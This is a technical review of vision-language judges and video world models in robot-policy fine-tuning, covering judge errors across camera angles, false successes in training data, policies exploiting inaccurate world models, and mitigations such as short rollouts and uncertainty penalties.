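Videos from different sources differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a judge failed. Guan and colleagues controlled for this by showing judges the same physical outcome from several directions. In a simulator, a robot arm either stacked a red cube on a green one or put it in a tray. They produced 348 end states, including successes and several types of failure, and rendered each from four cameras: low in front, at an oblique angle from above, straight down, and level from the side. This gave 1,392 images.

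The nine judges were two open Qwen models, RoboReward 8B, the DINOv2 classifier and five commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their inputs varied. RoboReward watched short clips, for example, and the classifier used only the oblique camera, so the study doesn't provide a fair ranking.

The judges' errors depend strongly on the type of failure and the camera, as the next table shows for the two Qwen models on two thirds of the scenes. In a "hover", the gripper is still holding the cube above its goal. "Behind" means the cube lies on the table behind the goal, as seen from the front camera, and "edge" means it rests at the goal's edge. Each row covers the failures that the judge accepted most often in that setting. The exception is the row for hovers over the tray seen by the front camera, a setting in which the judge accepted no failures of any type.

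| Judge | Task | Camera | Type of failure | Failures accepted | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack | Low front | Behind, hover | 24 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack | Oblique | Hover | 19 of 32 | 49 of 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray | Low front | Behind | 17 of 17 | 51 of 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray | Oblique | Edge, hover | 12 of 40 | 49 of 51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack | Low front | Behind | 11 of 18 | 42 of 49 |
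| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack | Oblique | Hover | 17 of 32 | 49 of 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray | Low front | Hover | 0 of 32 | 51 of 51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray | Oblique | Edge, hover | 18 of 40 | 51 of 51 |

Across all the images, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 9.8% of failures and Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 21.1%. But the larger model's errors were more concentrated. In a separate sample of randomly generated attempts, 62% of the failures it accepted were hovers viewed through the oblique camera, compared with 28% for the smaller model.

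Before running the judges, Guan and colleagues listed which cameras should reveal each type of failure. They expected the low front camera to miss a cube behind the goal and the view from straight above to miss a hover. Missing evidence is a good explanation for why the smaller model was wrong in all 17 cases with a cube behind the tray, because the tray stands between the camera and the cube.

An unseen gap beneath the cube is a poor explanation for why judges accepted the hovers as successes. They accepted them most often from the oblique camera, which should show that the cube is in the air, and less often from straight above, where the gap is invisible. The robot's hand covers much of the cube in the overhead view, which probably makes the scene look unfinished.

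Guan and colleagues also asked the judges whether the gripper was holding the cube, and found that some answered yes and still accepted the attempt. They then used a regression to measure how strongly the answers to this and three related questions predicted each verdict. In the tray task, reporting a grasp counted strongly against success for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8-flash, with weights of −1.47 and −1.41. The weights for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were close to zero (−0.05 and 0.02), compared with about −0.57 for a correct judge. These models ran with little or no extended reasoning, and the regression can't show how a model reached its verdict. But if a judge reports the grasp correctly and accepts the attempt anyway, a sharper image is unlikely to fix the error.

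Some of these errors may come from the wording of the question. The simulator counts the tray task as a success only if the gripper has released the cube, but the instruction is just "Put the red cube into the tray." A judge could reasonably accept a cube that is inside the tray but still in the gripper. Stating the release condition in the question might remove some of these errors without changing the model.

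### The gap behind the tray's rim

Qwen3.8-27B's perfect score on front-camera test images of the cube hovering over the tray was misleading, because the bottom of the cube was above the tray's rim in all of them. When Guan and colleagues later let a policy practise, it also produced lower hovers, and the judge accepted many of them as successes.

They then tested this difference directly in 40 new scenes. The tray's rim is 2 centimetres above its floor. In each scene, the gripper held the cube in four positions with its bottom above the rim, at heights of about 2.6 and 4.6 centimetres, and in four with its bottom below the rim, at about 1.0 and 1.6 centimetres. All 320 attempts were failures, and the model, question and cut-off stayed the same.

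| Camera | Accepted above the rim | Accepted below the rim |
|---|---|---|
| Low front | 0 of 160 | 148 of 160 |
| Oblique | 85 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Straight down | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Level side | 0 of 160 | 16 of 160 |

In the front view, lowering the cube by a few centimetres raised the judge's error rate from 0% to 92%. The tray's rim probably hides the gap under the cube, so the image looks much like one of a cube resting on the tray floor.

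The hidden gap does not fully explain the results from the other cameras. The side camera is even lower than the front one, so the rim must hide the gap there too, yet the judge accepted only 16 of the 160 low hovers. It may have seen the gripper around the cube more clearly from that angle. With the oblique camera, the judge made 85 errors on cubes held above the rim, where the rim could not have hidden the gap. A hidden gap makes errors more likely, but errors also depend on how the judge uses the evidence it can still see.

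"Hover" is too broad a category for testing a judge. A test set can contain many hovers and still omit the heights at which the judge fails. These positions are close to success, where a partly trained policy is likely to end up.

### When the video itself may be wrong

The images in all of these tests come from real cameras or physics simulators, so an object that disappears from view must be behind something or outside the picture. In a generated video, the object may have stopped existing. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) shows an orange vanishing during a rollout and another object changing into something else.

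It is unclear whether a judge should accept a video that shows good movements but impossible images. Rejecting it may discard the good movements, while accepting it may train the policy on the impossible images. World-Gymnast's prompt warns GPT-4o about artefacts, which could stop it from rejecting a video over a flickering background but could also lead it to overlook a missing object.

Guo and colleagues note that world models can also produce blurry predictions, particularly when objects touch or change shape. Contact is hard to judge even in a sharp video, and blur removes the few pixels that could show whether it happened. A judge that tends to assume success when the evidence is ambiguous would accept more failures as successes.

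A judge that sees only a few frames of a rollout can miss errors that occur between them. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Claude Opus 5.5 receives frames 0, 20 and 40 of each imagined rollout. If an object vanished at frame 25 and reappeared at the goal by frame 38, those three frames would look like an ordinary success.

Quevedo and colleagues, whose evaluation system later became known as WorldGym, ran the most direct early check of a judge for generated video. Before using GPT-4o to judge imagined rollouts, they tested it on videos with known outcomes from the LIBERO simulator and from RT-1, a collection of real robot recordings. GPT-4o accepted 81% of the successful RT-1 attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues give its balanced accuracy on RT-1 as 0.89, which implies that it accepted about 3% of the failures.

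This result is encouraging but limited. The same model reached only 0.69 on FailBench, which covers a wider range of robots and tasks. More importantly, Quevedo and colleagues tested the judge on real and simulated videos before applying it to generated ones, so the 0.89 doesn't account for mistakes caused by blur or vanishing objects in generated videos.

The whole system underestimated how often an ordinary policy succeeded in the simulator. It estimated 69% success on one group of tasks where the true rate was 91%, and 16% on another where it was 47%. Adding random noise to the policy's actions made the system greatly overestimate success. At the lowest noise level, it estimated 50% success when the policy succeeded in 9% of attempts.

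Quevedo and colleagues attribute the optimism to the world model, which they think is more likely to generate a success when the actions are unfamiliar. GPT-4o's low rate of false positives on simulator videos supports this. But the comparison tests the world model and the judge together, and a judge that misread distorted videos could produce the same numbers. The more recent evaluation with Claude Opus 5.5 has the same limitation, because it compares success rates in imagined rollouts with those of real robots. To measure the judge's share of the error, people would have to label what each generated video shows and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts.

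## How false successes get into fine-tuning data

In filtered fine-tuning, the quality of the training data depends on the share of accepted rollouts whose actions would work on a real robot. The policy, the world model and the judge all affect that share, and a short calculation shows how their errors combine.

### The share of accepted rollouts that would work

Let p be the share of imagined rollouts whose actions would succeed in reality. The world model shows a success with probability t when the actions would succeed in reality, and with probability h when they would fail. The judge accepts a video with probability a if it shows a success, and with probability b if it shows a failure.

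A rollout that would work can pass in two ways. Either the video shows the success and the judge accepts it, or the video wrongly shows a failure and the judge wrongly accepts that. The same two routes are open to a rollout that would fail, so

P(accepted | would succeed) = ta + (1 − t)b

P(accepted | would fail) = ha + (1 − h)b

Weighting these by how common each kind of rollout is gives the share of accepted rollouts that would work:

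share = p[ta + (1 − t)b] / {p[ta + (1 − t)b] + (1 − p)[ha + (1 − h)b]}

The VLAW experiments by Guo and colleagues give a value for each rate. Their starting policy succeeded in 46% of real attempts, so p = 0.46. After the world model trained on the policy's own rollouts, t went from 28/30 to 26/30 and h went from 11/20 to 1/20. A judge that answered only yes or no accepted 15 of 22 successes (a) and 8 of 18 failures (b). The table applies these rates to 1,000 imagined rollouts. A "perfect" judge accepts every video that shows a success and no others.

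| World model | Judge | Accepted | Accepted and would work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None (no filtering) | 1,000 | 460 | 46% |
| Before update | Yes/no | 617 | 306 | 50% |
| After update | Yes/no | 545 | 299 | 55% |
| Before update | Perfect | 726 | 429 | 59% |
| After update | Perfect | 426 | 399 | 94% |

With the original pair, filtering discards 383 rollouts and raises the share by only four points. Subtracting the second acceptance probability from the first shows why:

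P(accepted | would succeed) − P(accepted | would fail) = (t − h)(a − b)

The filter separates good rollouts from bad ones better when the difference between their acceptance rates is larger, and that difference equals (t − h)(a − b). In the original pair, t − h is 0.38 and a − b is 0.24, so the difference is about 0.09. The judge accepts 67% of the rollouts that would work and 58% of those that would fail.

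Improving only one component therefore has limited benefit. Even a flawless world model would raise the share to only 57% with the yes/no judge, and a flawless judge would raise it to only 59% with the old world model.

The share of accepted data that works also depends on the policy's own success rate. If the policy succeeded in 10% of attempts instead of 46%, that share would be 11% for the original pair and 66% for the best pair in the table. Contamination is therefore worst on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds, which are the tasks where it most needs new examples.

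These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what VLAW trained on. VLAW uses a stricter cut-off for its judge, and the rates come from different tests, with 50 five-second clips for the world model and 40 whole trajectories for the judge. The samples are also small, so one false success in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%, which would lower the 94% in the last row to 75%. The policy's real success rate is also a stand-in for p, because a policy that reacts to generated images may choose different actions.

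The formula also assumes that, once we know what a video shows, the judge's verdict doesn't depend on what would really have happened. An invented grasp may have glitches that make the judge reject it more often than a sound one, and the true share would then be higher. On the other hand, a 20-second rollout gives the world model more chances to err than a five-second clip.

### What the policy copies

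Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the eggplant, and the world model shows it lifting the eggplant anyway. Before the lift, the images look much like those a real camera would record. The policy learns to close the gripper in the wrong place when it sees such a scene, and can repeat this mistake on the real robot.

After the false grasp, the images show an eggplant in the gripper, and the policy learns to carry it to the sink. That movement would be sensible if the robot were holding the eggplant, but in reality the same actions would have left the gripper empty. The example also doesn't show the robot noticing a missed grasp and trying again, so a policy that copies it may miss the eggplant and move towards the sink anyway.

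*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* gives an example from a simulated task in which a robot has to pick up a cup and empty it. The same actions were run from the same starting state in the world model and in the simulator. In the world model's video, the robot lifts the cup and pours out the contents, but in the simulator the cup stays where it was. Fine-tuning on that video would teach the policy to make a pouring motion without having grasped the cup.

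When the judge labels a failure as a success, the policy learns a different mistake. The video may correctly show the eggplant landing beside the sink, so the images match the actions, but the policy learns to finish the task badly and may learn to stop there.

Accepted rollouts that would work in reality can still teach the policy clumsy movements, because it copies these along with the useful ones. *WebSTAR* (2025) measured this effect in agents that operate computers. It graded each step of a successful run and computed the training loss only on the good steps, keeping the others as context. This left about half as much data to learn from, but it consistently produced better agents than training on whole successful runs. A robot's mistakes are harder to separate this way, because a clumsy movement and the useful correction after it may be only a fraction of a second apart.

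A working sequence of actions may also come with wrong images. *Dream to Remember* (2026) isolates the effect of wrong images by replaying successful expert demonstrations inside a world model called A2World, so the actions stay the same and only the images change. One policy then learned from the real demonstrations and another from the imagined replays.

| LIBERO task group | Trained on real demonstrations | Trained on imagined replays |
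|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 74.5% | 70.3% |
| Goal | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Object | 82.4% | 88.9% |
| Long | 45.8% | 46.0% |

The replays were about as useful as the originals on these four groups, for which A2World had received extra training. On other LIBERO tasks, the results of the two policies diverged. So small errors in the images seem to do little damage when the world model has had extra training on the task. But expert actions are the easiest case for a world model, and a policy's own attempts would include less familiar movements.

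Fine-tuning a policy on its own successes may not help even when they are graded correctly. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, compared policies trained on demonstrations and their own correctly graded successes with policies trained on the demonstrations alone. Adding the successes gave no improvement beyond the evaluation noise, either with 1,000 rollouts of a policy that succeeded 32% of the time or with 10,000 rollouts of one that succeeded 60% of the time. This is probably because a policy's successes are mostly examples of what it can already do. False successes are therefore only one possible explanation when fine-tuning on imagined rollouts brings no improvement.

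### Errors over repeated rounds

Many systems repeat the procedure, using the fine-tuned policy to generate the next batch of rollouts. If the policy reproduced the accepted rollouts in the same proportions, its success rate in the next round would equal the share from the formula. That share is higher than p whenever t exceeds h and a exceeds b. Under these conditions, even a poor filter should improve the policy a little in every round.

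The weakness of this argument is that h and b are averages over many kinds of failure. Suppose that 46% of the first rollouts would succeed, 44% are clumsy failures, and 10% are near misses. The filter accepts two thirds of the successes, half of the clumsy failures, and 90% of the near misses. Overall, it accepts 57% of failures, almost the same share as in the first filtered row of the earlier table. The next table follows this hypothetical policy over six rounds, assuming that it trains only on accepted rollouts and reproduces each kind in proportion to its share of them.

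| Rounds completed | Would succeed | Clumsy failures | Near misses | Accepted by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 44% | 10% | 62% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 67% |
| 4 | 49% | 15% | 36% | 72% |
| 6 | 40% | 7% | 53% | 78% |

At first, the filter removes clumsy failures faster than near misses accumulate, and the rate of real success rises. Later, few clumsy failures remain, and near misses displace real successes because they pass the filter more often. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so on its own it would suggest steady progress.

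A filter can plausibly have such a blind spot, like the one Guan and colleagues found for cubes held just above the tray floor. The acceptance rates may also get worse as the policy drifts away from the world model's training data, a problem that *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves a similar pattern for a much simpler model, linear regression, retrained repeatedly on synthetic data that a verifier has checked. With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth. A slightly biased verifier helps in the short term by reducing random error, but then progress stops or reverses. A strongly biased one makes the model worse. With each round, the result depends more on the verifier and less on the original data.

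The robot experiments had mixed results. VLAW's success rate on real tasks rose from 46% to 74% after one round and 87% after two, with new real rollouts in each round. But when *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* reproduced the VLAW procedure with a different policy on a simulated task, the success rate fell from 59% to 46% and then to 14%, with 100 attempts per measurement.

Inspection of the reproduction's imagined rollouts found that some made no progress on the task, or appeared to make progress only because an arm was distorted or a gripper had vanished. Others looked plausible but showed motion that didn't match the actions. Both kinds would put bad examples into the training data, but no experiment tested how much of the decline they caused. The reproduction used only one task, so it shows that the loop can fail badly but not how often.

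### When real data dilute the errors

Most systems mix the accepted imagined rollouts with real data. If these rollouts make up a fraction m of the training examples and a fraction s of them would work, then m(1 − s) of all the examples are false successes. For example, if half the training examples are imagined and half of those would work, a quarter of the examples are false successes. Sharma and colleagues use a one-to-one mix of real and imagined data for a fine-tuning baseline, and suggest hallucinations and wrong verdicts as possible reasons for its weak results.

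*XPACE* (2026) keeps the imagined part much smaller. It uses a world model to generate short detours in which the robot strays from an expert's path and returns to it, with real video before and after. After filtering, these clips make up 8% of the training mixture. Even if half of them were wrong, the wrong clips would make up only 4% of the mixture.

VLAW is closer to the opposite extreme, with 500 imagined and 50 real rollouts per task in each round. If the judge accepted half of the imagined rollouts and the policy succeeded in 46% of the real ones, there would be about eleven accepted imagined rollouts for every real success. On VLAW's hardest task, drawing a circle, leaving out the real rollouts made the policy worse, and so did halving the number of imagined ones. The imagined rollouts were therefore evidently useful, despite any false successes among them.

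The overall proportion of false successes in the data can be misleading, because a policy chooses its action based on the scene. A thousand real demonstrations of opening drawers do little to correct a bad way of grasping an eggplant. Correcting the grasp takes real examples of the right action in similar scenes. Even then, a flow-matching policy can learn several actions for one scene, so it may keep the bad grasp and use it about as often as it appeared in the data for similar scenes.

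In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a data mixture helped even though it probably contained many false successes. They recorded 500 real rollouts, trained a world model on them and generated 512 imagined rollouts from matching starting states. The success filter kept 401 of the real rollouts (80%) and 480 of the imagined ones (94%). If the imagined actions would have worked as often as the real ones, only about 411 of the 512 would have succeeded, so at least 69 of the 480 accepted rollouts, or one in seven, would be false successes.

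Fine-tuning on all 881 accepted rollouts still improved the policy, though the gain was smaller with randomized starting states. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that filtered imagined rollouts are useful but incomplete as training data. However, the gain came from training on the whole mixture, so it doesn't show what the imagined rollouts contributed.

Results in *RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that bad examples matter less when more real data follow them in training. In their system, a video generator produces a robot video from an image and an instruction, and a second model estimates which actions would produce the motion. The estimate can be wrong even when the video looks right. A vision-language model that checks only the video can't detect this error, so their filter also checks whether the actions match the motion. The researchers first trained policies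 on real and generated data, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations of 24 simulated tasks.

| Generated data in the first stage | Success after 300 demonstrations | Success after 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Unfiltered | 22.7% | 34.0% |
| Filtered | 29.3% | 34.6% |

Filtering added 6.6 percentage points with 300 demonstrations but only 0.6 with 1,000. The unfiltered data were better than none in both cases, possibly because generated videos expose a policy to more varied scenes, which can help it even when some of the actions are wrong. A gain in success after training on imagined rollouts is therefore weak evidence that the world model predicted their outcomes correctly.

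### Rollouts selected by people

The largest reported gain from this kind of fine-tuning came from an experiment without an automatic judge. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) generated 400 imagined rollouts for each task, rewording the instructions or moving the arm to a random starting position to vary the attempts. People then picked out 25 to 50 rollouts that showed a success. The team fine-tuned the policy on only these and tested it on a real robot.

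| Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the object in a named position | 28.8% | 87.5% |
| Picking the larger or smaller object | 43.8% | 91.3% |
| Folding a towel in a named direction | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Average | 38.7% | 83.4% |

These tasks mostly test whether the policy can identify which object or direction the instruction refers to. A person can easily see in a video whether the robot reached for the right object, and this judgment depends little on the fine details of contact. A rollout with a slightly unrealistic grasp can still teach the policy to choose the block on the left.

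The world model also seems to have produced few false successes. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues ran three policies on seven kinds of task, and in all 21 combinations the success rate was lower in the world model than on the real robot. Some false successes could still have occurred if false failures outnumbered them. But several of the policies nearly always failed in reality, which left few chances for false failures, and their success rate in the world model was zero. This may be because the training data included about 19,000 failed attempts. VLAW started from the same world model, and its high rate of false successes appeared after further training on expert demonstrations of harder tasks.

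The benefit of the human selection is unknown because the team neither ran the selected actions on the robot to count false successes nor trained a policy on unselected rollouts for comparison. The team suggested that a reward model could replace the people but did not try one. They also fine-tuned only once, so errors could not build up over several rounds. They did not test whether the method improves a policy's physical skills under instructions it already understands, and they expected that their world model was not accurate enough for that.

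## How a policy exploits an inaccurate world model, and what limits it

In a single round of filtered fine-tuning, a policy can only copy false successes that it has already produced by chance. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning over many rounds can also make those false successes more common. If a movement earns reward only because the world model mispredicts its result, training makes the policy choose that movement more often. Researchers encountered this problem, called model exploitation, well before they trained robots on generated video.

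### Fireballs that disappeared

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small policy inside a learned copy of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from the far end of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The world model learned from 10,000 games played with random actions. It compressed each image to 64 numbers, then predicted the next 64 and whether the player would die.

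In early experiments, the policy found loopholes in the learned game that don't exist in the real one. It moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball did begin to form, the policy could move to make the fireball vanish.

This policy had an unusual advantage because its input included the world model's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. A VLA policy that receives only generated images has less information to exploit, but it can still learn which movements lead to false successes.

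The world model predicts a range of possible next codes and picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
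| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the two policies with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the policy did, so it could score well without finding a trick. A robot policy would have much the same problem in a world model that shows every grasp succeeding.

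Raising the temperature made the learned game more random, which brought the fireballs back and made the policy's tricks less reliable. The table doesn't show how much each effect contributed. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the policy did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard for the policy to learn well. Finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

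### Why training finds errors that tests miss

Suppose a policy uses ordinary grasps in 99% of its attempts, and these work half the time both in reality and in the world model. In the other 1%, it uses a grasp that always fails in reality but always succeeds in the model. Someone who checks 50 random rollouts against reality has a 60% chance of missing the bad grasp. It is also hard to detect from the average success rates, which are 50.5% in the model and 49.5% in reality.

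Suppose the judge makes no mistakes, and the policy trains repeatedly on the rollouts the judge accepts, learning to use each grasp in proportion to its share of them. The judge accepts the bad grasp twice as often as the others, so the odds that the policy uses it double each round. The bad grasp makes up 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten, when predicted success is 96% and real success is 4%. GRPO changes the proportions at a different rate, but it also favours rollouts that score above the rest of their group.

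The bad grasp spreads more slowly when ordinary grasps succeed more often. If ordinary grasps worked 95% of the time, ten rounds would raise the bad grasp's share only from 1% to 1.7%. A success judge gives a reward of at most 1, so a false success can't earn more than a real one. A policy therefore gains most from exploitation on tasks that it can hardly do. Tasks that reward speed or distance don't have this limit, so a world model that predicts an impossible speed can make a bad movement earn more than any real one.

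Training also takes the policy into situations that are rare in the world model's data, where errors are more common. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) saw this effect in simulated walking robots. They trained a world model on fixed recordings, then trained a policy inside it with no safeguards. The policy became about as good as those from some earlier methods. But on three of the four robots, its performance outside the world model fell quickly after a few hundred updates, although the world model had not changed.

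Zhou and colleagues found a milder version with generated video. The policy's success in their world model kept rising, while its success in the simulator that stood in for reality lagged behind. A constant gap could simply mean that the world model overrates every policy. A gap that widens during training is better evidence of exploitation, but it could also arise because the world model's predictions get worse as the policy changes.

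### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how a world model ranks policies. Let J(A) be the average total reward of policy A in reality, and Ĵ(A) its average total reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies A and B for which

J(A) > J(B) and Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A)

For example, A might succeed in 60% of real attempts and B in 50%, while the model predicts 65% for A and 70% for B. Anyone who relied on the model would replace A with B and lower the real success rate by ten percentage points. The definition uses the same, correct reward on both sides of the comparison, so it leaves out errors by the judge, which a policy can also exploit.

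Under this definition, a model can have large errors and still not be exploitable. If it overstated every policy's success rate by 20 points, it would still rank the policies correctly. A model that is never wrong by more than one point can be exploitable if it predicts 60% for a policy that achieves 61% and 61% for one that achieves 60%. This is the first reason low prediction error doesn't prevent exploitation, although a reversal this small would do little harm.

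The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. If the policies in such a set don't all earn the same real reward, a world model must either give them all the same value, rank them all exactly by real reward, or reverse the order of at least one pair.

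The theorem shows that if a model gives equal values to some policies that really differ, but not to all policies, it also ranks some worse policy above a better one. This is a stronger result than that two different rankings must disagree somewhere, because they could disagree only about ties. Without the theorem, we might think a model could value a careful grasp and a clumsy one equally without reversing the order of any pair.

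The proof compares gradients, which give the direction in which a policy's value rises fastest. For example, a policy might have two adjustable numbers, x and y. The real gradient is (1, 0), so only x matters. The model's gradient is (1, 0.1), which points in nearly the same direction. If x falls by 0.05 for each unit that y rises, the real value falls by 0.05 while the predicted value rises by 0.05. Two policies a small step apart along this line form a reversed pair. Such pairs are absent only if the two gradients point in exactly the same direction at every policy, and the proof shows that the rankings are then identical.

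Restricting training to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one. It covers the set of almost deterministic policies too. It doesn't cover a finite list of policies, so a world model could still rank five saved versions of a policy correctly.

The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it. In the example, training would follow the model's gradient, (1, 0.1), which would mostly raise x and improve the real policy. Once x could rise no further, training would keep changing y, and the predicted gains would no longer bring real ones. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the reversal.

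The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a policy whose action probabilities can vary separately in each state. Changing one weight in a neural network alters the policy's behaviour in many situations at once, so the policies the network can represent usually don't contain an open set. The gradient argument still works for the network's weights wherever the real and predicted gradients point in different directions, so reversed pairs are likely for neural networks too, even though the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

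### How far ahead the model is safe

Because small reversals may be harmless, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also uses a stricter definition, which counts a reversal only if both differences exceed a tolerance ε. Whether such a reversal is possible depends on how accurate the model is and how far ahead rewards count.

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The model's error, δ, is the largest difference between the predicted and real probabilities of anything that could happen in the next step, across all situations and actions. A reversal larger than ε is impossible if the effective horizon is no longer than

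H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives

H = [2 + √(0 + 400)] / 2 = 11 steps

The formula assumes a limit on the error in the model's value for any policy. For a reversal larger than ε, the model must overrate policy B's advantage over policy A by more than 2ε. Its errors on the two policies can add up to at most twice the limit, so the limit must exceed ε. H is the horizon at which the limit reaches ε.

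For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Reducing the model's error a hundredfold, from δ = 0.01 to δ = 0.0001, would lengthen the safe horizon only about ninefold, from 11 steps to 101.

A tolerance of 1 is too generous for a robot task in which success earns a single reward of 1, because the total rewards of two policies can't differ by more than 1. A tolerance of 0.1, or roughly ten percentage points of success, gives a safe horizon of only 3.7 steps at δ = 0.01. This limit is stricter than necessary, because the formula assumes that every step can earn a reward.

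A simpler calculation fits the robot task better. If each prediction has at most a 1% chance of departing from reality, the model and reality can agree for T steps with probability at least 0.99^T. Without discounting, the predicted success rate is then wrong by at most 1 − 0.99^T. This limit is about 10 percentage points after 10 steps and 33 after 40, the maximum number of actions in a World-Gymnast rollout.

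In practice, nobody can measure δ for a video world model. It describes the worst case, so one badly wrong prediction of a rare movement is enough to make it large, even if the average error on recorded videos is low. This is a second reason why low prediction error offers little protection. Comparing whole images would also push δ close to 1, because a generated image almost never matches a real one pixel for pixel. The safe horizon would then be only 1 + ε steps, even if none of the differences affected the task. The formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off between accuracy and horizon than for choosing the length of a particular rollout.

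### Short rollouts from real states

Researchers were already using short rollouts to limit such errors. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which stores the states that a policy visits in the real environment. Each rollout starts from a randomly chosen stored state, and the world model predicts only the next k steps under the current policy. Many such rollouts from different starting points can cover a 1,000-step task without any long prediction.

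Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how far the real reward can fall below the estimate from these rollouts. Apart from a constant factor, the limit is

ε_π γ^k / (1 − γ) + k ε_m

Here ε_m is the model's error under the current policy, and ε_π measures how much that policy differs from the one that collected the starting situations. The first term shrinks as rollouts get longer, because very short rollouts test the new policy only in places where the old policy went. The second term grows with every predicted step.

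Adding one more step lowers the limit as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than the model's error, ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If ε_m is 0.10 or above, it is best not to use the model at all. The same is always true under a cautious assumption about how the model's error grows as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues justify using the model by measuring the error, which grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

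On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule tested began with one-step rollouts and gradually extended them to 15 steps. Using one step throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. If the trained policy were exploiting the model's errors, its total reward would be higher in the model than in the real environment. The two agreed closely on Hopper, and on other robots the model tended to underestimate the real reward.

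These tasks suit short rollouts because they give a reward at every step. MBPO also learns a value function, which estimates the reward still to come after a rollout ends. A one-step rollout of the eggplant task would show the gripper slightly closer to the eggplant, and the judge could only mark the task as unfinished. GRPO has no value function to estimate later reward, and a group of eight rejected rollouts gives it no learning signal. Adding a value function would solve that problem, but errors in its estimates could also skew the policy's training.

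### Penalties and stops where predictions are uncertain

A fixed rollout length doesn't account for a world model being more accurate in some situations than in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts to that estimate. Two earlier methods change the reward instead. Both were designed for policies that train only on fixed recordings, where new attempts can't correct the world model.

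Kidambi and colleagues train four world models on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. If any two predictions for the next state differ by more than a threshold, the rollout stops and the policy receives a large negative reward. If this test catches every inaccurate prediction, a policy's reward in the modified model can't be much higher than its real reward. In their experiments on walking robots, real performance rose almost steadily with this method but collapsed in the version with no safeguards.

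Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward without stopping the rollout:

r̃ = r − λu

Each world model also predicts how uncertain its prediction is. The penalty uses the largest of these estimates, u, and λ sets how cautious the policy should be. With a penalty, the policy can pass through an uncertain situation if enough reward lies beyond it, whereas a rule that stops at uncertain situations would end the attempt there.

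They compared this method with MBPO, which has no penalty, on 12 sets of recordings from simulated walking robots. The average score was 36.7 with the penalty and 23.5 without it, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The penalty helped on 11 of the 12 sets. The exception was a set of Hopper recordings that included expert behaviour, where the score was 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, though results without it varied widely between runs. Kidambi and colleagues' method scored 108.7 on that set and averaged 64.4 over all 12. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that stopping is better than a penalty.

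Such caution can also rule out useful behaviour. A test for uncertainty may flag correct predictions because there are few similar recordings. If a robot's recordings only show it gripping an eggplant from above, a strong penalty could stop it from learning a better grasp from the side. Kidambi and colleagues' guarantee reflects this drawback, as it weakens the sooner the best real policy would enter a flagged situation.

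A moderate penalty still leaves room for new behaviour. Yu and colleagues trained a policy to jump as well as run from recordings of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learning to run. Under the new reward, the best recorded attempt scored 1,809. The policy trained with the penalty averaged 4,017, and the one trained without it averaged 2,971.

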